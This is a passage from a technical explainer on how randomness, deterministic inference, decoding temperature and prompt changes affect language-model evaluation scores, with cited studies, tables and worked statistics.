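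The same problem may affect the study's own estimate of normal fluctuation. Zhu and colleagues ran their standard evaluation twice, with 64 passes each time and no chosen seed, and used the difference between the two averages as the estimate. On AIME'24 the averages agreed to a tenth of a point for 18 of 20 models. Averages of 64 independent runs would typically differ by more than half a point, so the second evaluation must largely have repeated the random draws of the first. The default seed in vLLM, the software they used, could explain this. A 64-run average probably fluctuates more than they estimated, though still far less than a single run.

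### Tests that barely move

*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of six Arabic-language models, gives the strongest evidence that single runs can be reliable. Its developers ran every model three times on each of their Arabic tests, with the same prompts, settings and judges but a different seed each time. The standard deviation across the three runs was below one point in almost 90% of the results.

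On large tests such as ArabicMMLU, which has about 14,000 questions on school and university subjects, the variation in scores between runs averaged 0.2 points or less. A one-point lead on such a test is very unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

Comparing the 90% figure with the coding study requires some care, because three runs with a standard deviation of one point can still differ by up to two points, and a standard deviation from only three runs is imprecise. Scores also varied more on some of the smaller tests. On AA-LCR-Ar, which has 100 questions about very long documents, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. On AraDiCE-Culture, which has 180 questions, it averaged 1.3 points.

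### Why some tests vary more than others

The results are consistent with each other once we account for the number of items. If a model's answers to different items vary independently, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$, the standard error from the previous section. It equals this limit only when every item has the same success rate.

| Test and model | Source | Items | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Ceiling for independent answers |
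|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Zhu and colleagues | 30 | 64 | 31.2% | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| LiveMCPBench, MiniMax-M2.7 | Vaghasiya and colleagues | 95 | 23 | 69.4% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| AA-LCR-Ar, Jais-3-7B | *Jais 3* | 100 | 3 | 66.3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | 500 | 10 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 500 | 3 | 84.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
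| ArabicMMLU, Jais-3-32B | *Jais 3* | about 14,000 | 3 | 88.4% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

As the number of items rises from 30 to 14,000, the ceiling falls from 8.5 points to 0.3, and the measured values fall with it. Squaring the ratio of the measured value to the ceiling gives the share of the total variance that comes from prediction noise. This share is about half for the coding agent in the table. It is roughly 40% for ArabicMMLU, pooled over all six Jais models, although that figure is uncertain because each model was run only three times. Answers to a single ArabicMMLU question may therefore vary nearly as much between runs as results on a single coding task. ArabicMMLU scores are more stable mainly because the test has far more questions.

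The ceiling also depends on the model's success rate. With 500 items, it is 2.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 1.0 for one that scores 95%. This is one reason strong models look steady on easy tests. But a model that averages near 50% can still have a stable score, as the invented model C in the previous section shows.

The effect of task length is less clear. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* argues that longer tasks should vary more because early differences have more steps in which to grow, but it did not test this by varying length. Longer reasoning alone does not seem to make scores unstable. The Jais models used their high-effort reasoning mode in all the repeated runs, and Potatmitis and colleagues found no change in the spread of scores when they raised the reasoning effort of three models. A more certain effect of length is that tests made of long tasks tend to have few items,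 because long tasks are expensive to write and run.

Random scoring can add to the variation between runs. Automated tests grade SWE-bench Verified, and the Jais judges always chose the most likely token, but LiveMCPBench used newly written criteria in every run. A judge inside the system being tested can also add variation. Potatmitis and colleagues studied search strategies in which the system rates its own partial solutions to Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. When they replaced these ratings with an exact check, scores rose and varied less between runs. Better prompts and answer parsing also raised scores but left the spread about the same.

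LiveMCPBench is the only row in the table whose spread exceeds its ceiling. With 23 runs, an excess of this size could be chance. But the spread would be expected to reach the ceiling only if every task had the same 69% chance of success, which is implausible. Random variation in grading, if independent across tasks, would not push the spread past the ceiling. So something that affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool server being down, may have contributed.

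Hochlehnert and colleagues report two clearer cases on MATH500. Over three runs, a small Qwen model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with a ceiling of 2.2. A model trained from a small Qwen model had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with a ceiling of 1.5.

### Open-ended answers

The scores discussed so far are averages over many items, but some studies ask a model for one piece of writing and treat it as typical. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, tested how risky this is. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and a program counted the ideas.

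| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Version of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| New response from the same model to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

One stored response therefore gives a reasonable indication of how original a model's ideas are, but a much poorer one of how many ideas it tends to produce. The percentages also depend on which models are in the study. Among 12 models of similar ability, the same variation between responses would make up a larger share of the total variation.

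### Training the model again

The studies above reran finished models, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, repeated the training. They further trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek, using about 59,000 questions with worked reasoning. They did this three times with the same data and settings, changing only the training seed, which determined the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. Each model then answered the same Greek test, always choosing the most likely next token.

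The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The weakest model scored lower partly because it left out the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. It also scored about 20 points lower on logic questions.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the usual sampling error of a test this size at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. The ratio fits the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst models, but it rests on only three models, so the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The result shows that training noise can be large, but it gives only a rough idea of how large, and only for one kind of training on one model.

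This variation was enough to overturn five conclusions the researchers had already written down about which data and training recipes worked best. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 trained models for each method, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40. One accuracy difference, which concerned a second phase of training, did hold up. They had estimated it across 15 separately trained models.

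Some other measures hardly changed between training seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long. The lengths are better evidence of stability, because the rate of Greek reasoning was near its maximum and had little room to vary.

The same training method can produce different models, just as a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A checkpoint (one saved version of a model) is only one of the models the method could have produced. Testing it on more questions or repeating the evaluation gives a more precise estimate of that checkpoint's ability, but doesn't show how a model from another training run would score.

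Suppose that models A and B in the running example came from two training methods, each with a training standard deviation of 4.4 points. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of 6.2 points from training alone. A's five-point lead, with its paired standard error of 2.1 points, is good evidence that A is better than B but weak evidence that A's method is better than B's, because training both models again could easily reverse the order.

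The same limit applies to DeepScaleR's gain on AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the released model ten times, and the results support the claim that this model is better than its baseline. To show that DeepScaleR's training method reliably produces better models, researchers would have to train several models with it and test each one.

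## Do temperature zero and a fixed seed solve the problem?

They solve only part of it. Temperature zero removes the deliberate randomness from an answer, and a fixed seed repeats the random draws at higher temperatures. On most servers the same request can still return different text, because the server's other work slightly changes the arithmetic. Engineers can remove that variation, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly. The answer then repeats exactly, but it is still a single answer, and at temperature zero it may be one the model rarely gives in ordinary use.

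### How identical requests give different text

Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Just above 1, the next number BF16 can store is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the same three numbers in two orders:

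- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because 1.0016 rounds down to 1 and then 1.0027 does too.

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

The order changes with the number of requests that the server handles together, known as the batch size. A popular explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this explanation is incomplete. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

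Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, use different methods depending partly on batch size. With a large batch, a kernel can have one core add all the terms of each sum. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits a sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This adds the same terms in a different order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control.

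Most of these rounding differences have no effect on the text, because the most likely token leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues traced, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, while in the second run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs produced different words. Every later token depends on the words before it, so the rest of the answer can change. This is why the coding agents in the previous section varied about as much at temperature zero as at higher temperatures.

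Rounding differences can also change the output when the seed is fixed. One common sampling method gives each token a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then draws a number in that range and selects the token whose stretch contains it. If the seed produces 0.7300 and rounding moves the border between two tokens from 0.7301 to 0.7299, the same seed selects a different token.

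### Kernels that keep the same order

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 versions must have come from later splits.

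The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Later versions reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of the serving software SGLang built on these kernels and measured an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for the lab's improved version. In 50 trials on prompts cut from one long text, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS also replaced the usual sampling routine so a request with its own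 seed gives the same answer even above temperature zero.

A slowdown of a third matters little to a researcher who runs a model privately, since a one-hour evaluation would take about 80 minutes. It matters more on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a different method, reports that one request that needs determinism can force the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%.

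Batch-invariant modes don't cover every source of variation either. A server may also process a long prompt in pieces or reuse earlier calculations, and both can change the order of addition. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions and compared models' raw token scores bit by bit under four deterministic set-ups, two from vLLM and two from SGLang. Three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches on Gemma 3 4B, even when only the batch changed.

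A mismatch in the last digits doesn't necessarily change the text, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But the result means that switching on a "deterministic" mode is not enough to show that a particular model's answers will repeat. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both systems.

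### How much the hardware can matter

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the remaining variation affects scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.2 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was 1.0 points in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32.

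The AIME figure is large, because independent random answers to 30 questions would give a standard deviation of at most about 9.1 points. For this model, rounding errors at temperature zero moved the score about as much as deliberate sampling could have. The model reasons at length before it answers, so there are many chances for a near-tie. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the same study that does not reason this way, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

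Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip. On MATH500, the answers to more than 90% of problems diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also offer LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Their first recommendation is to sample several runs at a temperature above zero and report the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for researchers who can do only a single run at temperature zero.

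### Models behind an API

Most researchers reach commercial models through an API and can't choose the kernels or number format. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

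Individual answers changed more than the averages. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never wrote identical text all ten times. It was right at least once on 88% of the questions and right every time on 44%. For Mixtral-8x7B, those figures were 75% and 3%. Because these figures track each question across all ten runs, the 72-point gap is not a difference between the scores of two runs. On an easier task about following directions, GPT-4o chose the same option every time for 99.6% of questions.

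Atil and colleagues could not inspect the providers' servers, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its results were deterministic. Two studies from 2026 found a similar contrast. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports that, at temperature zero with fixed seeds, hosted models reproduced their outputs 22% of the time, compared with 96% for models run locally. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to different hosting companies. The share of sentences that always received the same label ranged from 26% to 92% across the models. For five of the eight, most of the variation arose within a single host, so choosing one host would not have removed it.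 The labels never changed when the researchers used their own hardware.

The most recent test covers models that were current in October 2026. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, asked seven commercial models whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. Each model had to return a label, such as "Satisfied", with a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki reached each model by two routes, for example through its developer's API and through a cloud platform. Each of the 14 combinations of model and route received 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days.

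The table shows a selection from the first day. It gives the number of prompts, out of 70, for which at least one of the five answers differed.

| Model and route | Label | Cited passages | Any text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6-Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
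| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6-Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, own server with batch-invariant kernels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the seven commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature zero. The OpenAI models and the two newer Claude models rejected the setting, and the Gemini models accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. A paper that reports "temperature 0" for one of these Gemini models is therefore reporting a setting that had no effect. For most of the seven models, the variation includes ordinary sampling, which researchers can't remove by setting the temperature to zero.

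Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more stable answers through Amazon Bedrock than through the Claude API, although the version and settings were the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but through each route it gave a different label on the second day for one or two prompts, which a one-day test would have missed. Even the zeros in the table are weak evidence that the answer to any single prompt is stable, since five identical answers only rule out a chance of change above 45% per run.

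Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic assessment system, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison with Gemma. The best evidence on the cause of the variation is a controlled test on the same server, with eight senders submitting requests at once. With batch invariance off, Gemma's text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and its label on five. With it on, none of the prompts produced any variation across the 350 outputs, but the run took 18% longer.

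### A repeatable answer need not be typical

Suppose a researcher does everything right and model A returns exactly the same text every time. The score is now reproducible, but what it estimates depends on the temperature. Decoding at temperature zero is called greedy decoding. If $y_i^{*}$ is the greedy answer to item $i$, and $p_T(x_i)$ is the chance of a right answer at temperature $T$, the two possible estimands for a fixed set of items are

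$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i, y_i^{*}), \qquad P_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_T(x_i)$$

The right quantity is $G$ for a product that runs at temperature zero and $P_{0.7}$ for one that runs at 0.7. $G$ can be higher or lower than $P_{0.7}$.

Miller gives an example with true/false questions. Suppose the model's success rates on the questions at temperature 1 are spread evenly between one-third and 1, averaging 67%. Greedy decoding gets a question right whenever its success rate is above one-half, which is true of three-quarters of the questions, so the score rises to 75% although the model has not changed. With 500 questions, the standard error falls slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9 points, but the estimate is eight points above the model's accuracy at temperature 1.

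If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, both scores average 50%, but greedy decoding raises the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging over more answers per question can't reduce the data variance, so temperature zero makes the score less precise than it could be. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature.

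Longer answers can widen the gap, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step regardless of where it leads. Suppose a model starts a problem with method one 55% of the time and method two 45% of the time. Method one leads to the right answer in 30% of cases and method two in 90%. Sampling then succeeds 57% of the time (0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.9). Greedy decoding always starts with method one, and if it then reaches a wrong answer, as method one usually does, it fails every time.

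*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling each token in turn reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts exactly, while greedy decoding does not. The greedy text can be very rare. If the most likely token has a 95% probability at each of 100 steps, sampling at temperature 1 would produce that exact text only about 0.6% of the time, though many of the other texts might mean the same thing.

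Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how success on individual questions changes with temperature. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. On nearly all questions, the model either always succeeded at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or always failed at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then got worse.

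The second group includes many easy questions that the model usually solves when sampling adds a little randomness. A greedy evaluation would mark them all wrong every time. The lowest temperature tested was 0.075, so the values at exactly zero are partly inferred, on the argument that a deterministic answer must be always right or always wrong. But the sharp change near zero still shows that greedy decoding can misrepresent what a model usually does.

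The opposite error matters for safety. When a prompt only rarely produces a harmful answer, the greedy answer is very likely a refusal, and repeating it 1,000 times does not measure the risk. Neither does repeating a run under one fixed seed, as the previous section showed.

### When determinism helps

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference should not be the default goal. They distinguish three kinds of stability: bitwise determinism (the output is identical), distributional reproducibility (different outputs keep appearing at the same rates) and semantic stability (the meaning or outcome stays the same even if the wording changes). They consider the last two more important, because a single fixed answer doesn't show what a model can sometimes do or how it sometimes fails. They report that deterministic tests underestimated the rate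 of rare dangerous outputs.

Some of their evidence supports a different conclusion. Several of the failures they describe appeared when they rephrased or reordered the prompts, and a researcher could find those at temperature zero too. They also concede that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and certain audits.

An engineer who is debugging can reproduce a bad answer exactly and then look for its cause. Suzuki argues that regenerating a record in an audit shows that the system still produces it, which a stored copy can't show. Suzuki accepts that statistical consistency is enough for questions about averages, but an auditor of a medical device has to check one decision about one document.

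Treating greedy decoding and deterministic software as separate choices resolves much of the disagreement. Batch-invariant kernels make the arithmetic reproducible at any temperature. Adding SGLang's per-request seeds would let a researcher draw 20 answers per item at temperature 0.7 and reproduce each one exactly. The researcher could then estimate the distribution of answers, and others could check the results if they had the model's weights and matching hardware and software.

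Suppose the developer of model A edits the system and runs a regression test on the 500 items under deterministic conditions. Twelve marks change, seven for the better and five for the worse. The edit caused all 12 changes, because nothing else differed. But even a trivial edit can change marks by tipping near-ties between tokens. When Suzuki moved the Gemma system to a different type of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed even though the prompts were identical. To find out whether the edit made model A more accurate, the developer would have to sample several answers per item before and after the edit.

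## What if the answers were generated under a different prompt?

If the stored answers were generated under a different prompt, the score describes the model under that prompt and may be far off for the new one. Changing the prompt can move a score by less than a point or by tens of points, and you can't tell which from the stored answers alone or from more runs with the old prompt.

### Three forms of prompt mismatch

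Prompt mismatch is any difference between the prompt that produced the cached outputs and either the prompt they are scored under or the prompt a claim is about.

The simplest case is a claim about how a model performs under one system prompt, based on outputs generated under another or under none. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Suppose model A in the running example answered its 500 items with no system prompt, and a company wants to deploy it with the instruction "Reply in one sentence". The company can't tell from A's 74% accuracy how often A will be right when it has no room to work through a problem.

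Mismatch also arises when researchers compute the probability of a stored text under a prompt that didn't produce it. Suppose A wrote a 100-token answer under a detailed prompt and gave each token a probability of 0.9. An analyst later feeds the answer back without the prompt, and each token's probability falls to 0.8. The same text is now about 130,000 times less probable. Using the wrong chat template (the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next) can also shift the probabilities.

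In the remaining form, researchers score fixed candidate answers and the model writes nothing. On a multiple-choice test, they compute the probability the model assigns to each option and mark it right if the correct option is the most probable. If the same model wrote freely, it might refuse, discuss the options without choosing one, or give an answer that isn't on the list.

### A limit on the error

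Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a general limit on how wrong a score from mismatched text can be. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of user prompts $x$, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the deployed model gives answer $y$. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability of $y$ in the text that the evaluation scores. Razeghi has in mind fixed datasets of candidate responses, but $q$ can equally describe the same model under an older system prompt. A loss $\ell(x,y)$ runs from 0 for a good answer to $L$ for the worst. The two risks are then

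$$R_{\text{on}} = \mathrm{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{off}} = \mathrm{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{E}_{y\sim q}[\ell(x,y)]$$

The on-policy risk $R_{\text{on}}$ is the average loss that users will meet, and the off-policy risk $R_{\text{off}}$ is the average loss in the store. The limit on their difference depends on the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions disagree:

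$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\pi(y \mid x)-q(y \mid x)\right|$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Both distributions sum to 1, so whatever probability $\pi$ adds to some answers it must take from others. The amount added and the amount taken each equal the total variation distance. For one prompt, the difference in average loss is

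$$\sum_y (\pi-q)\,\ell = \sum_{\pi>q}(\pi-q)\,\ell \;-\; \sum_{q>\pi}(q-\pi)\,\ell$$

Each sum on the right lies between 0 and $L \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, so their difference can't exceed $L \cdot \mathrm{TV}$ in either direction. Averaging over prompts gives

$$\left|R_{\text{on}}-R_{\text{off}}\right| \le L \cdot \mathrm{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q)\big]$$

Razeghi states the bound with $2L$ in place of $L$. This is valid, but twice as loose as necessary for losses that range from 0 to $L$. The factor of 2 is exact for losses that range from $-L$ to $L$, because that range is twice as wide.

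Suppose that under the old prompt a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, answers wrongly 20% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Under the new prompt, correct answers fall to 60%, refusals rise to 20% and wrong answers stay at 20%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, so the combined rate of wrong answers and refusals can rise by at most 10 percentage points. In this example it rises by the full 10, from 30% to 40%.

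That example has only three possible answers, but a long answer can be worded in a great many ways, and small differences at each token add up. Suppose the new prompt typically changes each token's probability by about 10%, up or down. If these changes are independent and the logarithm of their product follows a bell curve, the distance is about 0.13 for an answer of 10 tokens, 0.38 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000. With a distance of 0.89 and a stored error rate of 26%, the bound allows any error rate from 0% to 100% under the new prompt.

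The scores may be the same even when the distance is large, because two prompts may lead a model to the same correct answers in different words, and the distance includes every difference in wording. The bound must hold for the worst possible loss function, so for long answers it is usually too loose to constrain the loss a researcher cares about.

### Reweighting the stored answers

The standard correction, importance weighting, gives more weight to stored answers that the new prompt makes more likely and less weight to those it makes less likely. The weight of an answer of $T$ tokens is

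$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one for token $t$. The corrected score is the average of $w(x_i,y_i)\,s(x_i,y_i)$ over the stored answers. It is unbiased because multiplying by the weight cancels the old probability and leaves the new one. In the example with refusals, a right answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Right answers make up 70% of the store, and 70% times 0.86 gives the 60% success rate of the new prompt.

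Uneven weights make the result less precise. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{E}[w^2]}$$

which is roughly the number of fresh answers that would give the same precision. The average weight is always 1, so $\mathrm{E}[w^2]$ is 1 when all the weights are equal and grows as they spread out. If the token ratios are independent, their mean squares multiply. A typical change of 10% per token corresponds to a mean square of 1.01, so $\mathrm{E}[w^2] = 1.01^T$.

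| Length of answer | Mean square of the weights | Effective size of a store of 500 | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.10 | 453 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 185 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 tokens | about 21,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

For 1,000-token answers, the typical stored answer has a weight below 0.01. The average weight is still 1 only because very rare answers have enormous weights, and a store of 500 probably contains few or none of them. The corrected score will therefore usually be too low, but far too high if the store includes one of these answers.

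The mean square is a strict test because those rare answers dominate it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a less strict rule. In a fairly general setting, the number of samples needed is about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over answers drawn from the new distribution. In the 1,000-token example, $D$ is about 5, so roughly 145 answers are needed and a store of 500 looks sufficient.

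However, the rule only locates a threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the full theorem, in which the error also depends on how widely the log weights spread around $D$. With 500 answers of 1,000 tokens, the theorem guarantees only that the average relative error is below about 200%, which is too loose to be useful for a percentage score.

Researchers who train models on text from an earlier version face the same difficulty. *VESPO* (2026) describes the variance of whole-answer weights as growing exponentially with length. Some training methods make the weights less extreme by normalising them for the length of the answer, but this introduces a bias that depends on length, so an evaluator who used the method would no longer have an unbiased score.

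Importance weighting can work when answers are short, the prompt has changed only slightly, and the probabilities under both prompts are known, as they can be for one-word labels from an open-weight model. The old prompt must also have been able to produce every answer that matters. If top-p sampling excluded a token under the old prompt, weighting cannot recover the answers that contain it. Outputs cached at temperature zero are even more limited, because they include only the one answer that the old setting could produce for each input.

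The method also requires access to the model to compute the new probabilities. Someone with that access can usually just rerun the model under the new prompt. If the provider has withdrawn the model, neither is possible.

### How far prompts move scores

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

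Format also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same format for both did not make the comparison fair.

Those models are now old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including two commercial models released in 2025. It altered questions in ways that should not change the right answer, and reviewers judged that 99.8% of the sampled changes kept all the crucial information. The table shows the drop in accuracy from the most harmful change of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

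| Model | Word-level changes, such as typos | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Picking the most harmful change in each group exaggerates the drops somewhat, just as picking the best of ten runs exaggerates a score. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two closely matched models is enough to count as an altered ranking.

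For most open-weight models, they attribute about half of the variance in scores to prompt changes. But they ran each version of a question only once, so this share includes any prediction noise, and they call it an upper bound. Wang's measurements suggest that prediction noise alone can account for half of the variance when a model samples its answers, so the 50% figure can't show how much of the variance comes from the prompts.

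Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separated the effect of changing the system prompt from the effect of drawing a new answer. They wrote 16 system prompts with a small Qwen model and drew 128 answers to every question under each. On a set of instruction-following tasks, changing the system prompt mattered much more than drawing a new answer. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the reverse was true. System prompts that helped on some AIME questions hurt on others, so their effects partly cancelled out in the average.

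An average AIME score may therefore change little under a new system prompt that would greatly change an instruction-following score. But the result covers only the kinds of prompt this Qwen model wrote, and asking for one-sentence answers would probably lower accuracy on almost every AIME question.

Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning can change the gap between two models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) ran six models on seven tests from the HELM suite, each with HELM's plain prompt and four alternatives. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy was about six points higher on average than with the plain prompt, and the rankings changed on five of the seven tests.

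On MedCalc-Bench, a set of 1,000 medical calculations, changing the prompt erased one model's lead over another. With the plain prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. When told to reason first, o3 Mini scored 34.2% and Claude 35.3%. This is probably because o3 Mini reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt, while Claude, as tested, did so only on request. Each score comes from one run at temperature zero, with a margin of error of about three points, so the final one-point difference means little, but the loss of a 13-point lead is far too large to be noise. Someone who had only the plain-prompt answers would have concluded that o3 Mini was much better at medical calculations.

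### How much of this comes from the scoring?

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompts may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

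However, the comparison changed two things. For multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge scored answers the models had written. The improvement could come from a more flexible scorer, from having the models write their answers, or from both. On MATH, where both methods scored written answers and the conventional one used careful algebraic checks, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

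Romanou and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. Paraphrasing lowered most of their models' scores by less than a point or two, and the larger drops came from typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. GPT-5 was an exception, dropping 5.7 points when prompts were paraphrased.

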